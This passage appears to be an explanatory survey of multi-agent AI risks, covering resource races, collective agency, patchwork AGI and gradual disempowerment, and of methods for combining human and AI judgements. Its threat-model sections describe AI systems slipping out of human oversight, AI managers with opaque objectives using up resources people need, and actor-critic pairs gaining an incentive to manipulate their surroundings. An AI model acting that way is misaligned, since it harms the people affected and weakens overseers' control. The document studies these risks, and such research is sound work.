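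- Users can come into conflict even though their assistants serve them well. More accurate advice doesn't end the conflict and may sharpen it.
- A whole group can behave as if it had a goal, and keep moving towards it when individual members leave or change their minds. Correcting one member then achieves little.

### A race for nurses

Suppose ten hospitals need extra nurses for the same bad week, and the only agency has 100. Each nurse is worth £2,000 to whichever hospital gets them. The agency shares out its nurses in proportion to the booking fees that hospitals offer. If one hospital pays x and the other nine pay a total of Y, its gain in pounds is:

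gain = 200,000 × x / (x + Y) − x

Each hospital lets an assistant set the fee, with instructions to make that hospital's gain as large as possible.

| Fees | Nurses | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| All ten pay £1,000 | 10 each | £19,000 each |
| One pays £5,000, the rest £1,000 | 36 for the one, 7 for each of the others | £66,000 for the one, £13,000 for each of the others |
| All ten pay £18,000 | 10 each | £2,000 each |
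| One pays £1,000, the rest £18,000 | 0.6 for the one, 11 for each of the others | £200 for the one, £4,100 for each of the others |

Once every hospital pays £18,000, none can gain by changing its fee alone, so the assistants stop there. Each hospital has the ten nurses it could have had for £1,000, and 90% of what the nurses are worth has gone to the agency. With n hospitals competing this way, the fees use up (n − 1)/n of the nurses' value, so two hospitals would lose half of it.

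No assistant has made an error or disobeyed its hospital. The managers would all prefer a limit of £1,000, but each assistant could correctly advise its own hospital to break it. They need someone to enforce the limit, or one buyer acting for all ten. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the general pattern "competitive resource overreach", in which individually rational requests overload a shared resource even though there is a workable way to divide it.

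Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, tested how agents share a limited resource. Each of 16 agents had one job to complete on either of two simulated servers before a deadline. One server had recovered from a failure, but the official status report still listed it as down. In the last round of one test, nine jobs remained, and the recovered server could process six of them and the other server two. When agents running on Claude Haiku 5.5 learned that a request had succeeded on the recovered server, all nine chose it in each of the 24 repetitions. The other server stood idle, so six jobs finished instead of a possible eight.

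The news still helped, cutting missed deadlines from 30% to 19%, but a perfect division of the work would have cut them to 6%. Agents running on GPT-6 Luna did better in one version of the test because fewer of them made the same choice. About 74% chose the recovered server, and they missed only 10% of deadlines. This is close to what chance would produce, since nine agents who each independently chose that server with a probability of 75% would finish about 7.4 of the nine jobs on average.

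Unlike the hospitals' assistants, the Haiku agents served their own users badly. An agent that expected the other eight to choose the recovered server had a 6 in 9 chance of finishing its job there and was certain to finish it on the idle one. But if all nine had reasoned this way and switched, only two jobs would have finished. More reasoning can't solve this problem for agents that think alike, unless something makes them act differently from one another.

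Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, reports that more sophisticated groups can overload a scarce resource more often than simple ones, while some individuals "profit handsomely". The main experiment used seven agents running on very small, old models such as GPT-2. When only one agent could use the resource at a time, the most successful kind of agent won 84% of rounds, although the agents overloaded the resource in 92% of them. Agents also won by staying away from an overloaded resource, and at least about 90% of the most successful kind's wins must have come this way. The simplest group had an advantage because Johnson set its members to request the resource at exactly the rate its capacity allowed. The experiment is better evidence that groups can overload a resource than that intelligence causes the overload.

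### A taxonomy of failures

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) classifies failures by what the agents are trying to do. A failure to cooperate is miscoordination if the agents have the same goal and conflict if their goals differ. In collusion, agents cooperate when they should be competing, as some pricing agents have done.

In one demonstration of miscoordination, two copies of GPT-3.5 drove simulated cars in front of an ambulance. One copy had been trained on American rules, which require drivers to move right, and the other on Indian rules, which in this test required them to move left. Although each car followed the rules it had learned, the pair blocked the ambulance in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without the special training.

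Hammond and colleagues also list seven conditions that make failures more likely. The hospitals' assistants could run into all of them.

| Risk factor | How it might affect the hospitals |
|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Each assistant conceals how many nurses its hospital needs |
| Network effects | One assistant's mistaken estimate spreads to the others |
| Selection pressures | Hospitals replace assistants that don't bargain hard enough |
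| Destabilising dynamics | Every rise in one fee leads to rises in the others |
| Commitment and trust | No hospital believes that the others will respect a limit |
| Emergent agency | The assistants together acquire an ability or goal that none has alone |
| Multi-agent security | An attacker takes over one assistant and uses it to mislead the rest |

The evidence for these varies widely. Hammond and colleagues had a case study for every subject except emergent agency. They wrote in a footnote that they knew of no collective agency among advanced AI agents, and of none anywhere that posed an obvious risk.

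### When a group has a goal of its own

Collective goals are hard to look for without a test for them. No single termite has a plan for a mound, but people can predict what a colony will do by supposing it is trying to build one. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) turns this idea into a mathematical test. A group counts as a single agent if modeling it as one agent with a goal correctly predicts how the group responds when circumstances change.

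One common type of learning program has two parts, an actor and a critic. The critic tries to predict the reward each action will bring, and the actor chooses the action the critic rates most highly. Neither part aims to maximize reward, but Jørgensen and colleagues proved that the pair behaves like one agent that does. This matters for safety because the pair has an incentive to manipulate its surroundings to get more reward, and the usual analysis does not reveal that incentive when applied to each part separately.

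They also simulated five countries in which a total of 1,000 citizens voted on pollution levels. They then changed the citizens' preferences and tried to predict the new levels by treating each country as a single agent. When countries took the median vote, the predictions had 89% less error than a forecast of no change. When one randomly chosen citizen decided for everyone, the predictions had 9% more error than that forecast, so those countries did not behave like agents.

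By this standard, collective agency is common and often welcome. A country that takes the median vote meets it, and most people would prefer that country to one that picks a dictator at random. To prove that a group is dangerous, researchers would also have to show that its goal harms people and that its members can't easily change that goal.

More evidence has appeared since Hammond and colleagues wrote. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes studies in which populations of language models settled on shared conventions and developed collective biases without anyone directing them. In work by Riedl, agents told to consider what the others might do organised themselves into goal-directed units with stable roles that nobody had assigned. This is closer to collective agency, but a division of labour isn't harmful in itself.

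*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites research in which organisations of several agents met business goals more effectively but did worse on ethical criteria. It argues that aligned agents can form misaligned groups, but concedes that none of the studies it cites established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned. Faults in the individual agents could therefore explain some of the results.

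### General ability without a general system

Abilities can also emerge from a group. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind think that artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do any task that people routinely do, might first emerge from a network of individually less capable agents. They call this "patchwork AGI". Most safety research assumes instead that one company will build AGI as a single system, which the company can test before release.

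The argument begins with the uneven skills of individual models. A business that needs a financial report might use one agent to find company filings, another to extract the figures, a third to analyse trends, and a fourth to assign the work and write the summary. Specialised agents can be cheaper than one model that does everything, so companies have a reason to build many of them. Common technical standards then let the agents find and hire one another. As the network grows, it could eventually complete every task that people do.

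There might be no clear moment when a network becomes a patchwork AGI, and no single developer could test for it. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for networks that routinely solve problems no member can solve alone, across many subjects. The members could include people. Tomašev and colleagues would still count the network as a weaker form of patchwork AGI if agents set the objectives and hired people only for narrow jobs, such as physical work.

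The argument has two weak points. Agents with many different skills add up to a general ability only if they coordinate well, and the Haiku agents failed to divide nine jobs between two servers. The case for a patchwork also depends on individual models remaining good at some tasks and poor at others. Tomašev and colleagues observed that most models could not reliably complete software tasks that would take a person three hours. Single models have since become much more capable, so it now looks more plausible that one company will build a general system. The proposed safeguards would still matter, because general systems would also deal with one another.

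Tomašev and colleagues also suggest that a network might be easier to govern than a single model, because developers can't easily inspect a model's reasoning but could record and regulate transactions between agents. They propose several layers of protection, from market rules to human inspectors, and note that these work best if they fail independently. That may be difficult, since some layers rely on AI judges, which can share blind spots with the models they check.

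### Losing influence without a takeover

A network could also move towards a bad outcome without any identifiable person or AI steering it there. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Andrew Critch (2021) compares this to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one wanders off, the rest keep going and that friend usually catches up. Different people may lead at different times, but the group still arrives. Someone who wants to keep one friend away from the restaurant may find it easier to change the whole group's plan than to divert that friend alone.

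Critch's main example is a story in which companies adopt AI management software because those without it fall behind. The automated companies begin to trade mostly with each other. Because they supply cheap goods, regulators find it hard to show that anyone has been harmed. Eventually the companies use up resources that people need to survive. Critch tells the story three times, changing whether managers or engineers are automated first and whether banks adapt. In all three versions, competition to produce more drives the process and the ending is the same. Critch advises against treating such processes as agents, but argues that people may have to reduce the competitive pressure as well as align each AI system.

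In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give a fuller account of why people might lose influence. They argue that economies and states serve people's interests fairly well because people steer them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems can't function without people's work. In the United States, wages and other payments for labour make up about 60% of national income, and consumer spending accounts for about 70% of the economy, so companies need people as both workers and customers.

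If AI did most of the work, people would earn less and companies would have less reason to make what people want. A government funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens. Companies could use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, making these changes harder to reverse. Kulveit and colleagues think people might stay comfortable while losing influence, or might eventually be unable to afford basic necessities. They conclude that aligning each AI with its designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent this.

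Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this account includes only feedback that makes matters worse. People who lose jobs or political power may organise, strike, vote for new laws or refuse to use AI, and the resulting conflict could slow or reverse the process. Kulveit and colleagues anticipated some of this, arguing that companies would use economic power to weaken resistance. Jedlička disagrees with them about which pressure would be stronger, and neither paper measures this.

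Critch's story and *Gradual Disempowerment* are mainly about AI that replaces people. In a network where people consult assistants but make the decisions themselves, institutions still need people. That need protects people less if they just approve whatever the assistant recommends.

### What firms, bureaucracies and markets already do

All three kinds of problem occurred long before AI.

| | Inaccurate belief | Conflict between well-served users | Persistent goal |
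|---|---|---|---|
| Firm | Every department plans from the same faulty sales forecast | Departments compete for a fixed budget | The firm keeps seeking profit as its staff and owners change |
| Bureaucracy | Several offices rely on one outdated statistic | Each office shifts costs onto another | An office defends its budget after its original task is finished |
| Market | Investors trust the same mistaken credit ratings | Fishing crews exhaust a shared stock | Competition rewards lower costs, whoever finds them |

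A market doesn't have a goal quite the way a firm does, since it has no management to plan for it. But someone who wants to change its results often has to change prices or rules instead of persuading individual traders, much as Critch's walker has to persuade the whole group.

Shared AI could change these familiar problems in several ways, the simplest of which is speed. Human negotiators might take several winters to push the nurse fees up to £18,000, which would give the managers time to notice and agree a limit. Assistants could get there in an afternoon. AI also works at a larger scale, because a company can run thousands of copies of a negotiator that performs well.

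The problem is harder to see when people consult a model privately. Suppose ten hospital managers each ask the same model which day to book agency nurses, and it recommends Tuesday to all of them. Each manager sees only their own conversation, so the advice looks sensible until they all follow it and the agency's phone lines are jammed on Tuesday and quiet on Wednesday.

Organisations may also depend on the same AI without knowing it. Two hospitals can buy assistants from different companies, even though both assistants run on the same underlying model. Hammond and colleagues recommend public records of which products depend on which models and data, an idea that Bommasani and colleagues had earlier called ecosystem graphs.

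The largest difference would come from replacing people with AI, which is the change that worries Kulveit and colleagues. Firms and governments have always needed large numbers of people, who could refuse, leave or report what they saw. Institutions that ran mostly on AI would lose that check, and they would have no close historical precedent. This concern would remain even if every institution used a different model.

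AI could also make cooperation easier. Tomašev and colleagues point out that agents can exchange information very quickly, and that copies of one model may be less likely than people to work against each other. Ten assistants might draft an enforceable limit on nurse fees in minutes. Whether that would be good depends partly on who receives the fees. If the agency passes them on to the nurses, a limit would hold down the nurses' pay. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) warns that institutions can improve a group's performance without directing it toward desirable purposes, and argues that legitimate human authorities should choose the objectives.

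### Who is responsible

When many people and programs contribute to a harmful result, it can be hard to hold anyone responsible. Philosophers and lawyers call this the problem of many hands. According to Hammond and colleagues, the difficulty starts with a single agent, because a court might find neither its developer nor its user liable if neither intended the harm or could reasonably have expected it. With several agents, the court would also have to divide responsibility among them. One existing legal rule, joint and several liability, lets an injured person claim the full amount from any one of those responsible.

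Tomašev and colleagues think company law offers a model, because courts can hold a firm liable without deciding which employee was at fault. This model would suit a permanent team of agents with one owner, but it fits the ten hospitals poorly because they never formed an organisation and have no shared assets from which to pay compensation. Tomašev and colleagues also want every agent to have a verified owner and a tamper-proof record of its actions. The record would help trace an agent that lied or broke a rule. In the race for nurses, it would show ten hospitals making lawful offers, so nobody would be to blame and the hospitals would still need a new rule.

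### Why a network is hard to test before use

Developers usually test one model at a time, and the network may not exist until customers start using it. Testing every combination would be impossible, because even twenty assistants can form 190 pairs, 1,140 groups of three and more than a million groups altogether, not counting the different ways people might use them. Hammond and colleagues add that developers may have to test their unreleased products together, which commercial secrecy discourages.

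Small details can also change the result. When GPT-6 Luna agents in the server experiment received a short status report, 74% chose the recovered server after learning that it worked. When the report gave the same capacities but more detail about when they were measured, 98% did, and missed deadlines rose from 10% to 18%. A developer who tested only the short report would have expected too few missed deadlines. Tests can find some failures in advance, but someone with the authority to slow or stop the network also has to watch it in use.

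### The case that these are ordinary coordination problems

Sceptics can accept nearly all these examples and still deny that they reveal a new kind of alignment problem. Economists have studied races for shared resources for generations, and their remedies, such as quotas, taxes, property rights and competition law, don't require a theory of collective minds. Some proposals for aligning networks look much like these remedies. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should treat alignment as a property of the whole system, but a sceptic would say that the explicit rules, monitoring, rewards and sanctions it recommends are ordinary institutional design.

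Stories meant to show catastrophe without individual misalignment may also assume it. In Critch's story, the companies' real objectives are opaque settings that earlier training tuned for productive business. An AI manager with such objectives is already misaligned with the company's owners. A well-aligned manager would presumably tell the owners that food and water were running out, and work to secure them. Competition may force a company to produce efficiently, but that doesn't mean it must spend the proceeds on something its owners don't want. If keeping people alive costs only a small part of a very productive economy's output, companies that pay for it should be able to survive.

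Aligned assistants might even solve the coordination problems. The hospital managers could tell their assistants to negotiate an enforceable limit, and the assistants could help design one if the managers don't know how. On this view, researchers should concentrate on making each assistant do what its user wants, because users can then solve the remaining problems.

The best reply is that obedience can lead to a loss of control. Suppose a company's board reviews its AI manager's decisions every week, while rivals let theirs act without review. The company falls behind, so the board tells its AI to stop waiting for approval. The AI warns that it will make more decisions the board dislikes, but the board accepts the risk and the AI complies. Every board may wish that all of them had kept the reviews. None of the AI managers has deceived anyone, but the people in charge know less about what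 their companies are doing.

Sceptics can accurately call this a bargaining failure between boards, but such failures can persist even when people understand them, as overfishing has. The label matters less than whether assistants help people reach an agreement before the race does its damage. Researchers could test this by having groups of managers negotiate the nurse problem with and without assistants. If the assisted groups agreed on a limit more often, that would support the sceptics. If they reached £18,000 sooner and agreed no more often, the assistants would have made the managers' problem worse.

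## Ways of combining people and AI that keep errors apart

Shared advice can make a group's average answer less accurate because it puts the same error in everyone's answer. An organisation can prevent much of this without a better AI model by changing when it shows people the AI's answer and how it combines that answer with theirs.

### Recording judgements before advice

The simplest design keeps people and AI apart until both have answered. The planner collects each analyst's unaided forecast, asks the AI for its own, and then combines them. The AI's error enters the result once, with a weight the planner chooses, instead of through each of a hundred analysts. But the analysts must first work without the AI's help, and the planner has to trust that they did.

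Organisations more often use AI as an adviser, with the AI suggesting an answer and a person deciding. That works well only if people can tell good advice from bad. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), Berger, Analytis and colleagues reanalysed ten datasets with more than 41,000 human judgements, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos. When the AI disagreed with them, people switched to its answer only 34% of the time if it was right, and kept their own answer 80% of the time if it was wrong. Doctors in *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) did slightly better, correcting between 35% and 47% of their wrong diagnoses after AI help.

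AI models don't make the best use of advice either. In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024) showed GPT-4 and Claude 2 the median forecast of a human crowd. The models' accuracy improved by 17% to 28%, but a plain average of the human and machine forecasts was more accurate still. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) similarly found that a plain average of forecasts from several AI agents was hard to beat, and that a language model did substantially worse when it tried to merge them.

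Having people form their own judgment first does little good if they then see the AI's advice and make the final decision. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, gave 70 doctors written cases and a version of GPT-4 designed to discuss them. Doctors scored 75% without AI, 82% if they answered first and revised after seeing the AI's opinion, and 85% if they saw its opinion first. The last two scores did not differ significantly, and the AI alone scored 87%.

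The AI in that trial also lost some independence. Although it was instructed to analyse each case before considering the doctor's answers, its own list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of a sample of cases where it had received those answers, compared with 3% when it had not. An organisation that wants two separate judgements therefore has to hide the person's answer from the AI as well.

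### The hybrid confirmation tree

A planner can average numbers, but a yes-or-no question needs another rule. Suppose a health service wants to know whether a particular ward will run out of beds next week. The hybrid confirmation tree works like this:

1. A ward manager and an AI each answer without seeing the other's answer.
2. If they agree, the health service accepts that answer.
3. If they differ, a second manager, who has seen neither answer, decides.

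If each manager is right with probability p, the AI is right with probability a, and all their errors are independent, then:

accuracy = pa + p(1 − a)p + (1 − p)ap

The three terms are the chances that the first manager and the AI are both right, that the second manager backs a correct first manager against the AI, and that the second manager backs a correct AI against the first manager. If managers are right 80% of the time and the AI 90%, these are 72%, 6.4% and 14.4%, or 92.8% in total. The first manager and the AI disagree 26% of the time, so each question needs 1.26 managers on average.

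| AI alone is right | Tree is right | Managers needed per question |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 86.4% | 1.38 |
| 80% | 89.6% | 1.32 |
| 90% | 92.8% | 1.26 |
| 95% | 94.4% | 1.23 |
| 99% | 95.7% | 1.21 |

A majority vote of three managers would be right 89.6% of the time. Even if the third votes only when the first two disagree, the vote takes an average of 2.32 managers per question. An AI as accurate as a manager therefore gives the same accuracy with one fewer manager.

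In the last two rows, the tree does worse than the AI alone. The managers overrule the AI only when both disagree with it, so the tree helps only if two managers who agree are more reliable than the AI. Two independent managers who agree are right with probability p² / [p² + (1 − p)²], which is 94.1% when each manager's accuracy, p, is 80%. If the AI is 99% accurate, the managers would wrongly overrule it on about 4% of all questions and correct it on only 0.6%.

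Real data followed this pattern. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) tested the tree on six datasets, including medical images, geopolitical forecasts and predictions of who would be rearrested. The tree was 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote of three people, and needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgements. But the AI alone was more accurate than the tree on all six datasets. In five of them, people's answers resembled each other's more than they resembled the AI's, so agreement between two people was weaker evidence than the formula assumes.

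*Beyond AI advice* found that the tree was more accurate than using an AI as an adviser on all ten of its datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 points. Independent tiebreakers backed a correct AI 71% of the time, about twice as often as advised people switched to its answer. They were worse than advised people at rejecting a wrong AI, doing so 47% of the time compared with 80%. Because the AI was right on 77% of cases, the tree's gains were larger than its losses.

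That 47% is worse than chance. The tiebreakers had not seen the AI's answer, so they weren't copying it. They made the same mistake because the cases were hard for both people and AI. Keeping people and AI apart prevents copying, but not errors that come from the case itself.

The comparison also favoured the tree because it used more labour, with a second person deciding 22% to 49% of cases. With the same amount of labour, the advised person would sometimes have had a colleague too. The extra labour is most useful if the second person is the better judge. When Berger and colleagues simulated the tree with first judges from the weakest third of people, it was 17 points more accurate than AI advice if the tiebreaker came from the strongest third, but slightly less accurate than AI advice if the tiebreaker also came from the weakest third. A hospital could therefore let junior doctors make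 the first judgement and save its senior doctors for the disagreements.

### Mixed groups of doctors and models

A doctor making a diagnosis chooses among thousands of possible answers. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) combined doctors' and language models' diagnoses of 2,133 written cases. The doctors had already submitted 40,762 ranked lists of possible diagnoses through an online training platform. Five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, then each listed their top five diagnoses for every case.

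Software first matched different names for the same disease. Each diagnosis then earned one point for being first on a list, half a point for second, a third of a point for third, and so on. If a doctor lists pneumonia and then heart failure, and a model lists a lung clot and then pneumonia, pneumonia wins with 1.5 points. The researchers also gave more weight to sources that had done well on a separate set of cases.

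A doctor and a model together did better than either alone, and groups of several doctors and models did better still. This held even though the five models combined outperformed 85% of the doctors. Individual models left the right diagnosis off their lists in 34% to 54% of cases. In those cases, a single doctor named it 30% to 38% of the time, and a group of five doctors named it 55% to 65%.

In a study led by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, doctors and AI models tended to fail on the same cases. Doctors named the right diagnosis in 51% of all cases. If their errors had been independent of the models', they would also have been right in about 51% of the cases the models missed, but they were right in far fewer. The institute's claim in *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* that people and AI make systematically different errors is therefore only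 partly right.

However, doctors and models seldom failed in the same way. When a doctor and a model were both wrong, they put the same diagnosis first less often than they did across all cases, while two models that were both wrong agreed much more often. Points for wrong diagnoses were therefore spread over many diseases, while points for the right one added up. A group doesn't have this protection on a yes-or-no question, because everyone who is wrong gives the same answer.

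The method needs at least one doctor's own diagnosis for every case, and past cases with known answers to set the weights. The benefit may be smaller in practice because companies have since replaced all five models with better ones, and because the platform's editors chose cases partly for their teaching value and may have left out many of the simple ones that doctors usually see.

Adding people can reduce bias as well as error. In the headline experiment by Abels and Lenaerts, adjusting the weights to suit each kind of headline reduced but did not eliminate bias in groups made up only of models. In groups that mixed people and models, the remaining bias was not statistically significant.

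### Correcting forecasts after people have seen the advice

If analysts have already revised their forecasts, a planner can still correct for the overcounted advice. *Enhancing the Wisdom of AI-Assisted Crowds* proposes a correction that uses two forecasts from each person, one before seeing the AI's forecast and one after:

corrected forecast = revised average + k × (initial average − revised average)

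In this simple form of the procedure, a positive k moves the result back towards the initial average, and a negative k moves it further away.

In the earlier example, a hundred people with independent errors each gave two thirds of the weight to an AI with half the error variance of any one of them, although the best weight for the group's forecast was only about 2%. Suppose a hundred analysts do the same when their initial forecasts average 1,000 patients and the AI forecasts 910. Their revised forecasts average 940, but the best forecast is 998, so the planner should set k to about 0.97, which undoes nearly all the revision.

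The correction goes the other way if the analysts share many errors and give the AI too little weight. Suppose their errors have a correlation of 0.4 and they give the AI only a third of the weight, which brings their average down to 970. The AI should get about 45%, because the shared errors make the group's own average much less reliable. The best forecast is 960, and k is about −0.3.

In three laboratory experiments, the corrected forecast was at least as accurate as the revised average, the AI alone and the unaided crowd, and often more accurate. In practice, k is hard to choose because the two examples need opposite corrections, and the planner can tell them apart only by knowing how closely the analysts' errors are correlated and how good the AI is.

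An organisation whose staff always use an assistant may have no initial forecasts. *Neutral Pivoting* (2024) suggests asking each person for their own forecast and their guess at the average of everyone else's. Suppose the assistant told every analyst to expect 900 patients, and some analysts also know of local reasons to expect more. Those analysts raise their own forecasts but expect their colleagues to stay near 900. If the analysts' forecasts average 940 and their guesses about each other average 920, the difference suggests that the average gives too little weight to what some analysts privately know, so the planner should choose a figure somewhat above 940. The method needs no record of anyone's past accuracy.

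In 2017, Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed a similar rule for questions with a fixed set of answers. Their "surprisingly popular" rule chooses the answer that more people give than the group predicted. It can find the right answer even when most people are wrong, which a majority vote cannot do. In their tests, on subjects including state capitals, skin lesions and the prices of artworks, it made about 21% fewer errors than a majority vote.

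Suppose 100 analysts predict whether the winter will be severe. 60 of them follow an assistant that wrongly predicts it won't be, while the other 40 have read the ward reports and predict it will.

| | Number of analysts | Share they expect to say yes |
|---|---|---|
| Say no | 60 | 15% |
| Say yes | 40 | 40% |
| Whole group | 100 | 25% |

Since 40% said yes and the group expected only 25% to, the answer under the rule is yes. The rule works because people who know the right answer often know the common mistake too, while people who make the mistake expect little disagreement.

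Private AI advice could make this rule fail. If the 40 analysts didn't know that their colleagues had all received the same wrong answer, they might expect 80% of the group to say yes. The group's average prediction would then be 41%, slightly more than the actual 40%, and the rule would select no. A planner could prevent this by collecting everyone's answers, telling them what the assistant had said, and then asking for their predictions. The rule also fails if nobody in the group knows better, or if people ask the assistant to make the predictions for them.

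### Several AI advisers at once

Someone who doubts one AI model may ask several. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) tested whether this helps in an experiment with 348 people, most of whom saw advice from one, three or five AIs. Each person made 50 yes-or-no predictions about strangers, such as whether a defendant would reoffend. They answered, read each AI's prediction and reasons, and answered again. The AIs were simple statistical models, each right exactly 70% of the time, and GPT-4o wrote their explanations.

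People were more accurate with three advisers than with one in two of the three tasks. Their accuracy rose from 70.6% to 73.7% for predicting income and from 64% to 68% for predicting whether someone would want a second date. Five advisers were not significantly better than one in any task. When the five split three to two, their advice didn't significantly improve people's accuracy.

The number of advisers mattered less than whether they agreed. The table covers people who had three advisers and whose first answer differed from the majority's.

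| | Three AIs agreed | One AI dissented |
|---|---|---|
| Kept a right answer when most AIs were wrong: income | 21% | 60% |
| Kept a right answer when most AIs were wrong: reoffending | 42% | 75% |
| Kept a right answer when most AIs were wrong: dating | 32% | 65% |
| Adopted a right answer from the AIs: income | 90% | 46% |
| Adopted a right answer from the AIs: reoffending | 54% | 31% |
| Adopted a right answer from the AIs: dating | 59% | 37% |

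People followed the AIs more often because the AIs agreed with each other, whether the advice was right or wrong. Some of this added trust is sensible, but models share many of their errors, so three that agree may be little better than one. Adding a fake dissenter would not solve the problem, since people would also reject more good advice. It would be safer to show people how often the models are wrong together, or to record the person's first answer and combine it with the models' answers by a fixed rule.

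Letting people choose their own tools may also preserve some variety. *Metawisdom of the Crowd* (Atwell and Twyman, 2023) reports two experiments, with 947 and 1,198 people, in which groups were more accurate when members picked their own decision aids than when the researchers assigned the aids at random. That benefit would shrink if everyone picked the same aid.

### When the best member does better alone

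A person and an AI working together often do worse than the better of the two would alone. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) cites a review of 106 studies in which only 30% of combinations outperformed both the person alone and the AI alone.

For numerical estimates, it is easy to work out when a weaker member helps. Suppose the AI is more accurate than the person and neither leans consistently high or low. An average that gives the person some weight can beat the AI alone only if:

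correlation of their errors < AI's typical error / person's typical error

If the AI typically misses by 100 patients and the person by 200, adding the person's estimate to the AI's can help only if the correlation between their errors is below 0.5. If the AI improves until it misses by only 20, the correlation must be below 0.1. The more accurate the AI becomes, the more independent the person's errors must be for their estimate to help.

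Guo and colleagues studied rules that combine two members' answers to yes-or-no questions and similar choices, based on each member's confidence. They argue that no such rule can beat the better member when the correlation between their errors is above a critical threshold. In 4,000 pairings of a person with an AI that labelled photographs, teams below that threshold gained 4.2% on average. Those above it gained 0.3%, which was not distinguishable from zero.

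That contrast is useful, but their formula for the threshold holds only for members who do barely better than guessing. They say that two members who are each right 80% of the time need a correlation below 0.8. The formula gives 3.2 for that case, but a correlation can't exceed 1. The claim of impossibility is also too strong, because in the paper's own model of how people and AI weigh evidence, two equally good members gain at least a little from pooling their evidence unless it is identical.

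These calculations assume that the organisation knows how accurate the AI is, which it may not with a new model or a new kind of question. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) worked out when a person can be sure of benefiting from the AI without knowing this. The benefit is certain if the AI's answers have some known minimum relation to the truth and its errors don't tend to go in the same direction as the person's. If they do, the AI has to be more accurate, or the person less accurate, before the benefit is certain.

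GPT-5 didn't meet this condition. When it predicted the results of 43 social science experiments, its errors had a correlation of 0.22 with those of human forecasters. For forecasts of world events, the correlation was 0.96, although much of that may come from outcomes nobody could have foreseen.

Byun and Wilder also tried prompts designed to make GPT-5's errors different from people's. Only one of 12 combinations of prompt and task made the correlation between the two sets of errors negative. On the social science experiments, a prompt for contrarian reasoning changed the correlation from 0.22 to −0.34. GPT-5's own predictions became less accurate, but the combined prediction improved, with a squared error 6.5% lower than the best prediction from the human forecasts alone. A developer who chose between the two prompts by GPT-5's accuracy would have picked the one that gave the worse combined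 prediction.

### What people add to a more accurate AI

The gains from adding people shrink as AI improves, but they shrink more slowly for a group than for one person. The table shows how much the error variance falls when a planner adds human forecasts to an AI's forecast and gives each the best possible weight. The figures apply when people's errors are unrelated to the AI's and the errors of any two people in the group of one hundred have a correlation of 0.2.

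| AI's error variance, if one person's is 1 | Fall from adding one person | Fall from adding 100 people |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | 71% |
| 0.1 | 9% | 32% |
| 0.01 | 1% | 5% |

If one person's errors had a correlation of 0.3 with the AI's, giving that person any weight would hardly help in the second row and would make the forecast worse in the third. If the AI is far more accurate than people who have the same information, the best forecast is close to the AI's own.

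People often have information that the AI lacks, though. In the diagnosis studies, doctors and AI worked from the same written case, so the doctors couldn't use what they would have noticed by examining the patient. The analyst who knows about the seaside town's January visitors is useful because the AI doesn't have that information, even if it is better at nearly everything else. An organisation that wants such information should ask people what they have seen as well as what their overall judgement is, since that judgement may mostly repeat information the AI already has.

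Having people judge a sample of cases without the AI also provides a check on it. If a new version begins to misread a certain kind of case, they have some chance of noticing, as long as they don't make the same mistake.

Another reason to keep people involved, according to Berger and colleagues, is that laws and professional rules often require a person to answer for a decision. The tree guarantees that at least one person has agreed with every outcome. That may be worth having, but it doesn't make the decision more accurate. With an AI that is right 99% of the time and managers who are right 80% of the time, the tree would lower accuracy by more than three percentage points compared with using the AI alone.

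### Measuring failures on the same cases

Average accuracy can't show whether a person and an AI will catch each other's mistakes. Suppose doctors and two AI tools are each wrong on 10% of cases. The doctors and the first tool are both wrong on 8% of cases, while the doctors and the second tool are both wrong on only 1%. A rule that chooses between the doctor's answer and the AI's can then be right at most 92% of the time with the first tool and 99% with the second.

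Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, propose that hospitals measure this overlap on their own patients before they adopt a tool. Doctors record a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, the AI diagnoses the same cases, and reviewers mark both against a standard agreed in advance. In their invented example, an audit of 1,000 cases gives these counts:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
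|---|---|---|
| Doctor right | 845 | 60 |
| Doctor wrong | 80 | 15 |

The doctor is wrong on 95 cases and the AI on 75. If their errors were independent, they would both be wrong on about 7 cases (95 × 75 / 1,000). They are both wrong on 15, or 2.1 times as many.

Amoei and colleagues suggest, as one possible rule, rejecting a tool if this ratio is above 1.2. By their own calculation, a doctor and an AI whose errors were independent would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases, and 60% of audits with 20,000, because joint failures are too rare to measure precisely. The rule could also reject a useful tool. The AI in the example was right on 80 of the 95 cases the doctor got wrong, which is valuable if a second doctor can settle the disagreements.

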